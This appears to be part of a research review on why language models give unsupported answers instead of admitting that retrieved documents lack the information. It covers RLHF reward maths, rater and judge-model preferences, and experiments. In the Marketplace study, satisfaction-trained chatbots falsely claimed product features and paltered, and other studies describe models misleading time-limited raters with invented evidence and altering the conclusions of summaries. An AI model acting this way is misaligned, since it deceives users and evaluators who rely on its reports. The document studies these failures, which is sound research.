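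The wording of the prompt also affected the comparison. BioASQ contains only yes-or-no questions, and the prompt told the models to answer "yes" or "no", or "Unanswerable" if they were unsure. When Wen and colleagues removed the yes-or-no instruction, abstention without a passage rose to 55.7% for Llama 2 chat and 54.2% for Vicuna, and the difference between the two models nearly disappeared.

The two models also differ in more than the amount of instruction tuning. Vicuna's developers tuned the pretrained Llama 2 on ShareGPT conversations, whereas Meta gave Llama 2 chat both instruction tuning and preference training. Vicuna's larger response to a missing passage could therefore mean either that instruction tuning encourages abstaining or that preference training discourages it.

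Comparisons with pretrained models give the finding some support. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models tend to abstain when the retrieved document is distracting or random, even if they could have answered without it. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), Pandere, Ranka and colleagues gave pretrained and tuned versions of three models a false statement, such as that a footballer plays basketball. When the statement was a single sentence, the pretrained Llama model followed it 67.5% of the time and the tuned one 26.3%. The tuned models mostly reverted to their own knowledge, but they also more often gave neither answer; for Gemma, this rose from 0 to 48 of 870 prompts. When a longer, coherent passage made the same false claim, both versions nearly always followed it. As with Llama 2 chat, a released "instruct" model may have gone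 through more than instruction tuning.

### Adding too much and abstaining more

The findings are easier to reconcile because both studies tested Vicuna models. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version was unfaithful on passages that contained the answer. In those by Wen and colleagues, a larger, later version abstained fairly readily when the passage was removed. Chat data can apparently produce a model that elaborates when it has material and declines when it has none and the prompt offers that option.

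The instructions also differed in difficulty. The model can choose the single word "unanswerable" at the start of its reply, but to avoid adding new information it has to check every sentence against the source. Instruction tuning might well improve the first ability without improving the second.

An admissions assistant usually faces a harder case than an empty prompt, because its search returns pages about the right university that lack the rule. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-3.5 is much less likely to abstain when the passage is on topic. It abstained on 99% of the answerable SQuAD2 questions when they swapped the passage for a random one, but on only 53% of the altered questions, where the passage was still on topic. The two groups contained different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

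There is good evidence that instruction tuning can cause unsupported additions, but the evidence that it causes over-answering is indirect. The missing experiment is to tune copies of one model on examples with and without documents, as Lee and colleagues did, and then test them on related passages that lack the answer. A third copy could train on examples in which the right response is to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which follows abstention through the stages of Tülu's training, likewise suggests adding more prompts with underspecified context to instruction tuning.

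## Whether raters and reward models prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance

The user-satisfaction hypothesis depends first on whether raters and reward models prefer a response that answers the question to one that admits ignorance.

### From choices to a reward

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score r and assumes that, for two responses A and B to the same prompt,

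P(A chosen over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Only the difference between the scores matters, and rearranging the formula gives it directly:

r_A − r_B = ln[P / (1 − P)]

A reward model learns its scores by minimising the average of −ln P(chosen response over rejected response) across all comparisons. Suppose 70% of raters choose the admissions assistant's invented 75% minimum over a response saying that the rule is missing. The loss is then lowest when the invented minimum scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other response.

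In the earlier formula for the optimum of RLHF, where β weights the penalty for drifting from the starting model, this gap gives

odds of answering after training = odds before × [P / (1 − P)]^(1/β)

Starting from even odds, a model that reached this optimum would answer at these rates:

| Raters who choose the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
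| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |

With β at 1, the model matches the raters' split. A lower β weakens the penalty and moves the model towards the majority's preference, so the 30% who wanted an admission lose nearly all their influence. The starting point also matters less. If an assistant was initially four times as likely to admit the gap as to invent a figure, it would invent one 58% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. DPO has the same optimum, and *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.1 as DPO's standard default.

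A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores, which developers often adjust. The table therefore shows the direction of the pressure better than its size. The Marketplace experiment by Liang and colleagues measures the effect of actual training.

Even with good raters, a reward model can reward the wrong response if it can't distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons between an answer and an abstention, 90 have sufficient context, and raters choose the answer in 95% of those. The other 10 have insufficient context, and raters choose the abstention in 60% of those. Overall, the answer wins 89.5% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish the two groups learns a reward gap of about 2.1 in favour of answering and applies it to every question, including those where most raters preferred an abstention.

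### How people rate a refusal

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 US adults to each rate an AI system's responses to 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written correct and false answers to these questions, and each participant saw one response per question. One group saw only answers, half of them false. The other four groups also saw two or four refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question", and two of these groups saw a brief reason with each refusal.

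Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals on average, and correct answers scored 0.75 points higher than false ones, which implies that a false answer scored roughly 1.6 points above a refusal. Participants had some sense of which answers were false, rating them 0.82 points lower for accuracy, but still found them more satisfying than refusals.

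If these ratings were used as a training signal, replacing a refusal with a false answer would raise the reward about twice as much as replacing a false answer with a correct one. Even an assistant that was certain to be wrong would get a higher reward for answering than for refusing. Nahar and colleagues warn that RLHF on preferences like these could teach models to guess, although they did not train a model on them.

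When two of the 18 responses were refusals, adding a reason such as "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Refusals that gave a reason still scored about a point below false answers.

The admissions case differs from the study in ways that probably favour abstaining. All of the study's questions had known answers, so a refusal always withheld an answer the participant could have had. There were no documents to show that a refusal was justified. Participants rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer", and a bare refusal doesn't contain one. An assistant that confirms the degree and test requirements and then says which rule is missing gives the student much more than "I'm unable to answer". Nahar and colleagues did not test such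 partial answers.

The penalty also depends on whether raters judge single responses or the whole system. When participants evaluated the whole system at the end, on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, the five groups gave similar scores. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than those that did. Reward models usually score single responses, so a reward based on entire conversations might penalize occasional abstentions much less. Occasional refusals did not lead participants to consider a system's other answers more accurate.

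The Bradley-Terry formula takes choices between two responses, so ratings of single responses can't go straight into it. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses, collects such choices. An analysis that Nahar and colleagues cite found that voters there substantially penalized refusals on ethical grounds, but people may resent those for reasons that don't apply to admissions of ignorance.

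The same limit applies to *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people. Participants took on a harmless or malicious motive for a request, such as collecting old jokes for a coffee-table book or reworking them to offend people. They then rated a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal. They preferred full answers whatever the motive. Among the refusals, they least disliked "partial compliance", a vague, general reply that never openly declines. It lowered ratings on positive measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

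That finding would be a poor guide to handling missing information. To comply partially, the admissions assistant might say, "Universities look for a solid academic record, and requirements vary by programme". This reply contains no invented figure, but the student doesn't learn that the rule is missing and has no reason to ask the admissions office. If raters reward replies like this, training could reduce outright invention without making the assistant more open about the gap.

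### Whether a rater would notice the gap

Unlike the student, a paid rater could check whether a stated minimum is invented, but only if given the documents and enough time to read them. The rater can confirm a claim by finding one sentence that supports it, but must read everything to establish that no such sentence exists. In the test of judge models described below, the supplied contexts average about 1,000 tokens, and the longest exceeds 11,000.

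People without the source documents seem to be poor at spotting made-up answers. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which users questioned AI-generated personas. Some questions had no answer in the underlying material. The personas made one up 52% of the time, and users accepted it in more than half of those cases.

People who examine the source do better. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 411 pairs of summaries that human annotators had scored for factuality and, separately, for overall quality. In 94% of pairs, the summary with the higher overall score was at least as factual as the other. That figure overstates how often annotators preferred the more factual summary, because the two summaries tied on factuality in 301 pairs. In the remaining 110, the more factual summary had the higher overall score about 85 times, or roughly three-quarters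 of the time. These annotators had the source text and explicit instructions to look for errors, unlike someone clicking a thumbs-up button. None of the pairs involved an abstention.

The choice that matters most is between an unsupported answer and an honest abstention, made by raters who can see the documents. The evidence here measures this choice directly for models acting as raters, but not for human raters.

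### Judge models on unanswerable questions

Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench to test how well judge models compare responses based on supplied documents. It contains 2,000 response pairs in eight groups covering abstaining, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness.

In two groups of 250 pairs, the judge chooses between an answer and an abstention. The documents in the first group contain the answer, so the judge should choose it. The second group uses questions from FaithEval whose documents lack the answer, so the judge should choose the abstention. A language model wrote both responses to these unanswerable questions, instructed to decline in one and to give a specific answer in the other. The two kinds of response average 64 and 63 tokens, so the judge can't use length to identify the right choice.

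One of these questions asks how many feet lower New Hampshire's largest lake is than Lake Kanasatka. The passage describes both lakes but gives no elevations. The abstention and the competing response both point this out, but the competing response then estimates the elevations and concludes that the difference is 6 feet.

Judges often favour a response because of its position, so Xu and colleagues showed them each pair twice, once in each order. "Consistent accuracy" is the share of pairs for which the judge chooses correctly both times, so random guessing scores 25%. They told every judge that a faithful response should decline to answer when the context lacks the information.

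| Judge | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.6% | 48.0% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6% | 32.4% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 82.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 43.2% |
| SFRJudge-8B | 70.8% | 22.0% |

None of the 20 judge and general-purpose models exceeded 52% on the unanswerable questions, and six scored below 25%. Seventeen of the 20 did better on the answerable ones. If the models were only bad at checking passages, they should make both kinds of error about equally often, so the imbalance suggests that they prefer answers to abstentions. The comparison is rough, because the two groups use different questions, and an abstention may be easy to reject when the passage plainly contains the information said to be missing.

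A score below 25% doesn't prove that a judge prefers answers, because a judge that always picked the first response would score 0, so results from a single ordering are easier to interpret. In the ordering where each judge did better overall, SFRJudge-8B chose the unsupported answer 69% of the time, SFRJudge-70B 54% and o1 46%. SFRJudge-8B, the smallest of the three, is close to the 70% in the worked example, while o1 slightly favours the abstention.

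Training a model to judge seems to strengthen its preference for an answer over an admission of ignorance. SFRJudge-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to judge responses, scores 43 points higher than the original Llama model on answerable questions and 21 points lower on unanswerable ones. The 70B version shows the same pattern with smaller changes. Xu and colleagues suspect that the training data for judges is built on the assumption that every response tries to do what the user asked, and so contains few examples of correct abstention.

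The wording of a judge's instructions can greatly change its preference. When Xu and colleagues told judges to focus on whether declining was valid, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 48.0% to 72.8% on unanswerable questions but fell from 59.6% to 40.4% on answerable ones. Llama-3.1-8B reached 93.6% on unanswerable questions and 0% on answerable ones, so it favoured abstentions almost regardless of the passage. The weaker judges had favoured answers too often, and the new instruction mostly made them favour abstentions too often instead. DeepSeek-R1 gained 6 points on unanswerable questions and lost 3 on answerable ones, while o1 hardly changed.

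All of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones may be better at this, but many models still in use had their preference training in that period.

### Reward models and the length of an abstention

Unlike a prompted judge, a conventional reward model takes no instructions about what to value, so its preferences are closer to the signal that RLHF optimises. Xu and colleagues tested Skywork's popular 27-billion-parameter reward model by putting the documents in the prompt with the question. The model scores each response separately, so their order has no effect and chance performance is 50%.

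The Skywork model scored the abstention higher in only 20.8% of the unanswerable pairs and preferred the unsupported answer in the other 79%. When both responses were answers, it did much better, picking the faithful one in 77.6% of the question-answering pairs. Its trouble with abstentions is therefore unlikely to come only from ignoring the documents. These percentages don't measure how large the score gap was on any question, however, and the gap would have to be large relative to β for training against this reward to push a language model strongly toward answering.

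Franzone and colleagues evaluated more models on a held-out part of ContextualJudgeBench with about 50 unanswerable pairs. They report that models often score an attempted answer above an abstention even when the context is insufficient. Skywork's smaller reward model preferred the abstention in 2% of the unanswerable pairs. Selene, another specialist evaluator, did so in 32%, and SFRJudge-8B in 50%. SFRJudge-8B reached only 31% in its better ordering when Xu and colleagues tested it, so the method of extracting a preference evidently affects the result.

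Most of the other models in the comparison were ordinary language models without a reward output. They preferred the abstention in 20% to 36% of the unanswerable pairs, but preferred the answer in 74% to 93% of the answerable ones. To get a score from such a model, Franzone and colleagues added up the log-probability it assigned to each token of a response r with T tokens:

summed score = Σ log p(rₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

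length-normalised score = summed score / T

Every token's log-probability is zero or negative, so a longer response tends to have a lower sum, regardless of its quality. Abstentions tend to have higher sums because they are usually short. In LegalRewardBench, Franzone and colleagues' set of legal comparisons, abstentions on unanswerable questions average 12 tokens, while the competing answers average 104.

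Suppose a model assigns an average log-probability of −0.5 per token to a 12-token abstention and −0.2 per token to a 104-token answer. The abstention has the higher sum (−6 against −20.8), but the answer has the higher average. A researcher who compared the sums would mistake the effect of length for a preference for honesty. On answerable questions, the same bias towards shorter text would make the model look too ready to abstain.

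LegalRewardBench pairs 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, with six sets of retrieved passages each. Three sets include the passage that answers the question, and three leave out that passage and everything else on its topic. Four language models responded to each question using each set, and a judge model labelled the 2,400 responses, producing 1,220 comparisons. Of these, 610 pair a proper answer with a needless abstention, and 347 pair a proper abstention with an unsupported answer.

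To limit the length bias, Franzone and colleagues lengthened the short responses and used the length-normalised score. Before any further training, two small models, Ministral-8B and Gemma 2 2B, preferred the right response in 59% and 62% of the legal comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. Both models were therefore weak evaluators, but these totals combine both kinds of abstention with other errors, so they don't show whether the models favoured answering or abstaining.

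Length can't explain the preference for answers in ContextualJudgeBench, where the responses are almost equally long. But log-probability measures how predictable a text is, not how good it is, and a detailed account of what a passage lacks may be less predictable than a confident answer. Results from Skywork's reward models are better evidence about preference training, because those models learned their scores from comparisons.

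Reward models don't give every refusal a low score. Zheng and colleagues scored their five kinds of response with five reward models and GPT-4o, and found that most of these evaluators shifted their preference towards flat and explained refusals when the request came with a malicious motive. Several ranked the flat refusal highest, although users disliked it most. So reward models probably don't score abstentions low just because they contain the language of refusal. Abstentions are also easy to recognise. When Franzone and colleagues had four judge models label responses as attempts or abstentions, any two of them agreed 99.9% of the time on average. The gap is more likely to be in the training examples, as Xu and colleagues suspect, and retraining on comparisons in which a correct abstention is preferred did make the reward models better at preferring one.

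## What training on user satisfaction does to claims about missing information

Raters and reward models often score an unsupported answer above an honest abstention. These scores do harm only if training on them changes what a model tells users. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al.) tests for this change in its Marketplace experiment, which is set in an online shop.

### A product table with a gap

A customer asks a shop's chatbot which of three microwaves has a quick-start button, and which of those is cheapest. The chatbot can see a table that lists the button for options A and C but marks it "not specified" for option B, the cheapest. The customer can see only the prices. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, at first named A and C and added that the table did not clearly specify the feature for B. After training on customer satisfaction, it replied that all three had the button and recommended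 B.

Liang and colleagues built 3,600 cases like this from 1,200 shopping scenarios. In each scenario they took the cheapest item and wrote three versions of its table entry, with the requested feature present, absent or unspecified. A judge model then classified each reply by what it claimed about that feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8B before and after the training:

| Feature in the table | Reply claims it is present | Reply admits uncertainty | Reply claims it is absent |
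|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The middle row most closely matches the student's missing grade rule. Positive claims about unspecified features rose from 20.9% to 84.5%, and admissions that the value was unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The over-answering rate, which counts both positive claims and equally unsupported claims that a feature is absent, rose from 37.7% to 90.3%. The rate for the older Llama-2-7B rose similarly, from 38.3% to 89.1%.

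The bottom row shows a more serious failure, because there the trained model usually contradicted the table outright.

### A customer who could not check

The trained models came from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers call their method RLHF, but the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B rather than people. Llama played a customer who needed a particular feature, read one conversation with each of two shops' chatbots, and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. It never saw the product tables. The researchers collected 10,000 of these choices for training and 1,000 for validation.

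A customer in this position cannot tell a true "yes" from a false one, so both earn the same reward. The formula for the optimum of RLHF therefore predicts that training will multiply the odds of claiming the feature rather than admitting uncertainty by the same factor, whatever the table contains. The results fit this well when "yes" was unjustified. The odds rose by a factor of 26 when the feature was unspecified and 24 when it was absent. The factor was only about 10 when the feature was present, but in that case the model rarely admitted uncertainty even before training.

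By the same formula, a slight preference could produce this change. A 26-fold increase corresponds to a score difference of about 3.3β, because ln 26 ≈ 3.3. With β at 0.1, DPO's usual default, the difference is 0.33, which would result if raters chose the positive claim 58% of the time. The 58% figure is an illustration, not an estimate of what the simulated customer preferred.

Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with real people in ten of the training scenarios, with 30 people judging each one. In all ten, the majority chose the same shop as the simulated customer. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, since a true agreement rate of 75% would still produce ten matches about one time in 18.

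A separate study with 200 people raises doubts about how strongly real customers would reward false claims. Each participant used one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. The first was trained on immediate satisfaction, and the second on feedback that a simulated customer gave after learning how the purchase turned out. Right after the conversation, people rated the first, misleading version 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69. Simulated customers rated two similarly trained versions of Llama-2-7B 0.95 and 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, where the human ratings would be about 0.37 and 0.35. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but human feedback might push a model towards false claims much less than the simulated feedback did.

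The false claims still harmed participants. After they learned whether the product met their requirement, their average rating of the first chatbot fell from 3.74 to 2.65. Its regret rate, which reflects whether buyers would return the item, was 64%, compared with 23% for the second chatbot.

### Claims and beliefs

A model could make more false claims because it had become worse at reading the table, or because it had stopped reporting what it read. To separate these explanations, Liang and colleagues asked the model a direct multiple-choice question: does this option contain the required feature, yes or no? They treated the probability p of a "yes" as the model's belief. They then compared p with the claim in the model's reply to the customer, coded as y = 1 for a claim that the feature was present and y = 0 for a claim that it was absent. Their "Bullshit Index" is

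index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs, while an index near 0 means that the claims either track the beliefs closely or systematically state the opposite.

Training raised the index by 0.285. The link between the table and the claims also weakened. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become not so much confused about the truth as "uncommitted to reporting it".

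However, the belief question had no "unknown" option. A model that had read "not specified" could only divide its probability between "yes" and "no", so its answer can't show whether it recognised that the value was missing. The model may also have answered multiple-choice questions as it did before because the training used sales conversations and didn't cover that format. The results are good evidence that the model could still use the table when asked directly, but weaker evidence that it knowingly misled the customer.

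### Misleading without a false claim

The trained models also made more statements that were literally true but misleading, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. In one example, the customer insists on a HEPA filter, but the table doesn't list the filter type of the cheapest vacuum cleaner. The trained model recommends that vacuum cleaner as "the cheapest option that may meet your requirement" and praises its price, without mentioning that the filter type is missing. An admissions assistant could do the same by telling the student that 70% "may well be enough".

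Paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points and unverified claims by 55.6, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini. Paltering also became more harmful to customers. The researchers scored each customer's outcome as −1 if the item bought lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid if the item was suitable. With the other kinds of misleading language held constant, paltering lowered this score by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after.

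These labels are less reliable than the labels for simple claims about features. In a separate check, human annotators barely agreed about which replies contained paltering, although the judge matched their majority view in 70% of cases.

### How far the result carries

The Marketplace experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can cause severe over-answering, but its conditions made this more likely. The models were small, the prompt cast them as customer service chatbots for a shop, and training and testing used the same kind of conversation. Liang and colleagues also deliberately rewarded the models using feedback from customers who didn't know the outcome, to contrast it with feedback from customers who did. The design is still realistic, because as far as they know, developers of existing advice chatbots also train on ratings of the conversation itself. They give Amazon's shopping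 assistant as an example.

The effect was much smaller outside the shop. On BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, the four types of misleading language increased by about 8 to 10 points, compared with 27 to 58 in the shop. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, an existing benchmark, which include question answering and summarisation, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy fell only from 0.44 to 0.43.

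Both models already replied like chat assistants before this training, so they may have been Meta's chat versions. If so, they had already gone through general preference training and still acknowledged missing information more than 60% of the time. The experiment would then show the effect of adding one particular reward, not the effect of preference training in general.

### Altering what the documents contain

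A model can also be unfaithful when no information is missing. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models accurately summarise claims they disagree with. Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of short research reports. The reports in each pair are identical except for the conclusion, which agrees with what models generally believe in one report and conflicts with it in the other. In one pair, for example, one report concludes that infants should sleep on their backs and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs.

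The model has to summarise each report in one sentence. A summary is faithful if it gives the conclusion as written, and the model may add a clearly separate note that the conclusion is wrong. The faithfulness gap is the difference between the two kinds of report:

gap = P(faithful, given a conclusion the model agrees with) − P(faithful, given one it disagrees with)

Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap, in percentage points, at successive stages of training for four open models:

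| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After correctness rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO widened the gap in all four models. Tülu 3 8B remained faithful to about 96% of the reports it agreed with, but its rate on the others fell from 89.6% to 70.1%.

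The alterations also became harder to notice. On safety-related topics, Tülu 3 70B reversed the report's conclusion without warning in 6.2% of its summaries before DPO and 46.9% afterwards, while visible hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. A parent reading such a summary of the infant sleep report would get sound advice but not learn that the report recommends the opposite. That could matter a great deal to someone using the model to check documents for dangerous errors.

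### How much DPO adds

The gap rose from 6.3 points after instruction tuning to 26.1 after DPO, so DPO added 19.8 points, about three times as much as instruction tuning. Zahraei and colleagues separate the two contributions in the same way, using their own training run, in which they put Llama-3.1-8B through instruction tuning and DPO on Tülu 3's data. In that run, the gap was 9.7 points after instruction tuning and DPO added another 12.1, so instruction tuning accounts for about 44% of the total.

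Among the released models, that share ranges from about 13% for Tülu 3 70B to 50% for Olmo 3 32B. The calculation also attributes all of the first gap to instruction tuning, although the pretrained model may already have tended to correct claims it disagreed with. Zahraei and colleagues describe DPO as the largest single contributor but not the sole cause. They add that their results can't separate the effect of DPO as a method from the effect of the preferences the models learned through it.

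### Harmlessness, helpfulness and truth

A wish to please the user is a poor explanation for these results, because someone who asks for a summary has no obvious reason to prefer one that reverses the document's conclusion. Zahraei and colleagues give more weight to harmlessness, proposing that preference data treats repeating a dangerous claim as a much worse mistake than summarising a document badly. Consistent with this, the gap for Tülu 3 8B after DPO was 52.4 points on safety topics, 21.0 on factual and mathematical ones, and −3.0 on contested questions, where models have no firm view.

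To test the explanation, they repeated their training run after removing examples in which the assistant refused, warned or otherwise acted on safety grounds. The gap after DPO fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety topics but rose from 20.8 to 25.0 on factual and mathematical topics. The overall gap barely changed, from 21.8 to 20.2.

Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but their figures support a smaller role. About four-fifths of the gap on those topics remained when the model was trained without the safety data, and DPO still added 18 points to the gap. The filter for safety data may have missed some examples, but it removed enough to cut the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4. The rest of the preference data probably contributed to the gap too.

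A preference for true statements could be part of the reason. Zahraei and colleagues had Tülu 3's reward model score pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses to reports of various claims. The faithful response scored higher in only 23% of pairs when the claims were plain factual errors, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth, compared with about half of pairs for health misinformation and 97% for contested questions. In this setting factuality and faithfulness conflict, so rewarding factuality can make a model less faithful.

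The reward model is only a partial explanation, however. The safety topics produced the widest gaps, yet across all of them the reward model preferred the faithful response in 79% of pairs. The researchers had written those responses from templates. With real model outputs, the reward model slightly favoured the unfaithful responses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Changing the preferences appeared to help, but only in comparison with standard DPO. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the DPO stage for Tülu 3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of a report the model disagreed with. Under the same prompt, the gap was 10.7 points for the retrained model, 21.6 for the standard DPO model, and 6.3 for the instruction-tuned model they started from. Training on faithful summaries therefore did not narrow the original gap, and some of the apparent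 benefit may come from leaving out the standard preference data. The researchers did not test whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

### InstructGPT and the missing middle stage

Older evidence appears to contradict the user-satisfaction hypothesis. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, looked at "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing a supplied passage or answering questions about it, where the response should use only information from the prompt. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its responses to these tasks, and InstructGPT did so in 21%. Unlike the Marketplace models, InstructGPT learned from human preferences.

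This comparison combines the effects of two training stages, because InstructGPT went through instruction tuning and then RLHF, while GPT-3 went through neither. According to OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, the rate of invented content, combined across model sizes, was 41% for GPT-3, 8% after instruction tuning and 17% after RLHF. Instruction tuning therefore produced the improvement over GPT-3, and RLHF reversed part of it.

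The figures by stage thus fit the hypothesis better than the headline result does. They also show that instruction tuning can reduce invention when people write the example responses and the prompts include tasks with supplied text. They don't show why the rate of invention rose during RLHF, though longer responses are one possible reason. They also don't separate questions the text could answer from questions it couldn't, so the extra inventions may have been additions to otherwise correct answers.

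### Raters who have the text but little time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested models on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. On the passage questions, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24%. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

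The passages contained the answers, so the study doesn't measure over-answering. It does show that giving raters the source is not enough if they don't have time to check the response.

### What the rewards had in common

In the Marketplace experiment, the simulated customer had no way to penalise a false claim. InstructGPT's raters could see the whole prompt, and their instructions treated added details that weren't in the source as a failure of truthfulness. This difference may explain why RLHF raised the rate of invention by 9 points in InstructGPT and over-answering by more than 50 points in the Marketplace experiment, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison proves little.

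Giving judges access to the source would not have prevented the alterations in FaithConflict, because a judge could read the infant sleep report in full and still prefer a summary with safer advice. To protect faithfulness, the reward must penalize departures from the document even when the result is true or well meant.

A university that trained its admissions assistant on students' thumbs-up ratings would be much closer to the Marketplace experiment than to InstructGPT. The student can't see the admissions rules, so their rating could reward the answer months before they learn, if they ever do, that the assistant invented the 75% minimum.

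## Rewards for correct answers as a rival cause

An assistant could learn to invent the 75% minimum without being trained to please users. Correctness rewards usually give zero to both a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know", so a model trained on them loses nothing by guessing.

### Why a guess never scores worse

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then

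expected score of guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score of abstaining = 0

Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If the admissions assistant flips a coin to answer whether a 70% average is enough, its expected score is half a point, compared with zero for saying that the rule is missing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a grader awards only 0 or 1 and gives every abstention 0, abstaining is never among the best responses, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They add that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because the grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

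Their main concern is the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, a judge model rates each response from 1 to 10, but an abstention may still score below a fair response that contains invented material.

Developers who pick the model with the highest accuracy will tend to pick one that guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, but it was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

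### The same scoring as a training signal

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the argument from benchmarks to training. It discusses GRPO, a common algorithm for training on correctness rewards. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and GRPO makes each one more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average.

Suppose one of eight responses is a lucky guess, three are wrong and four abstain. The average reward is 0.125, so the lucky guess is 0.875 above average and the other seven are each 0.125 below. Training then makes the guess more likely and the abstentions, like the wrong answers, less likely.

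If none of the eight responses is correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. A problem with no answer therefore wouldn't by itself train the model to guess. The pressure against abstaining comes from problems the model sometimes solves, where discouraging "I don't know" is reasonable because an answer exists. The resulting habit of answering does harm only if it carries over to questions whose answer is missing, and only experiments can show whether it does.

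### Taking points off for errors

With a penalty of k points for a wrong answer, the expected score of guessing becomes p − k(1 − p). Abstaining still earns 0, so it is the better choice when

p < k / (1 + k)

With k = 1 the threshold is 1/2, and with k = 3 it is 3/4. A model that is 60% sure should answer when k = 1, because it expects to gain 0.2 points, and abstain when k = 3, because it expects to lose 0.6. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 3/4 threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

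Kalai and colleagues tested how such penalties change the apparent value of a method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They ran it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Judging from their scores, it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. GPT-5 therefore does worse with the method when graded on accuracy alone, but its average score rises from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error loses one point.

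The researchers also put the scoring rule in the prompt. Models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the error-reducing method, so they would have done better by never answering.

Changing the rewards during training can help too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trains models with a reward for "I don't know" as well as for correct answers. Moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

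### Calibrated but still unfaithful

Penalties like these encourage calibration (here, answering only when the answer is likely enough to be right) but not faithfulness, because the check compares the answer with the truth rather than with the documents.

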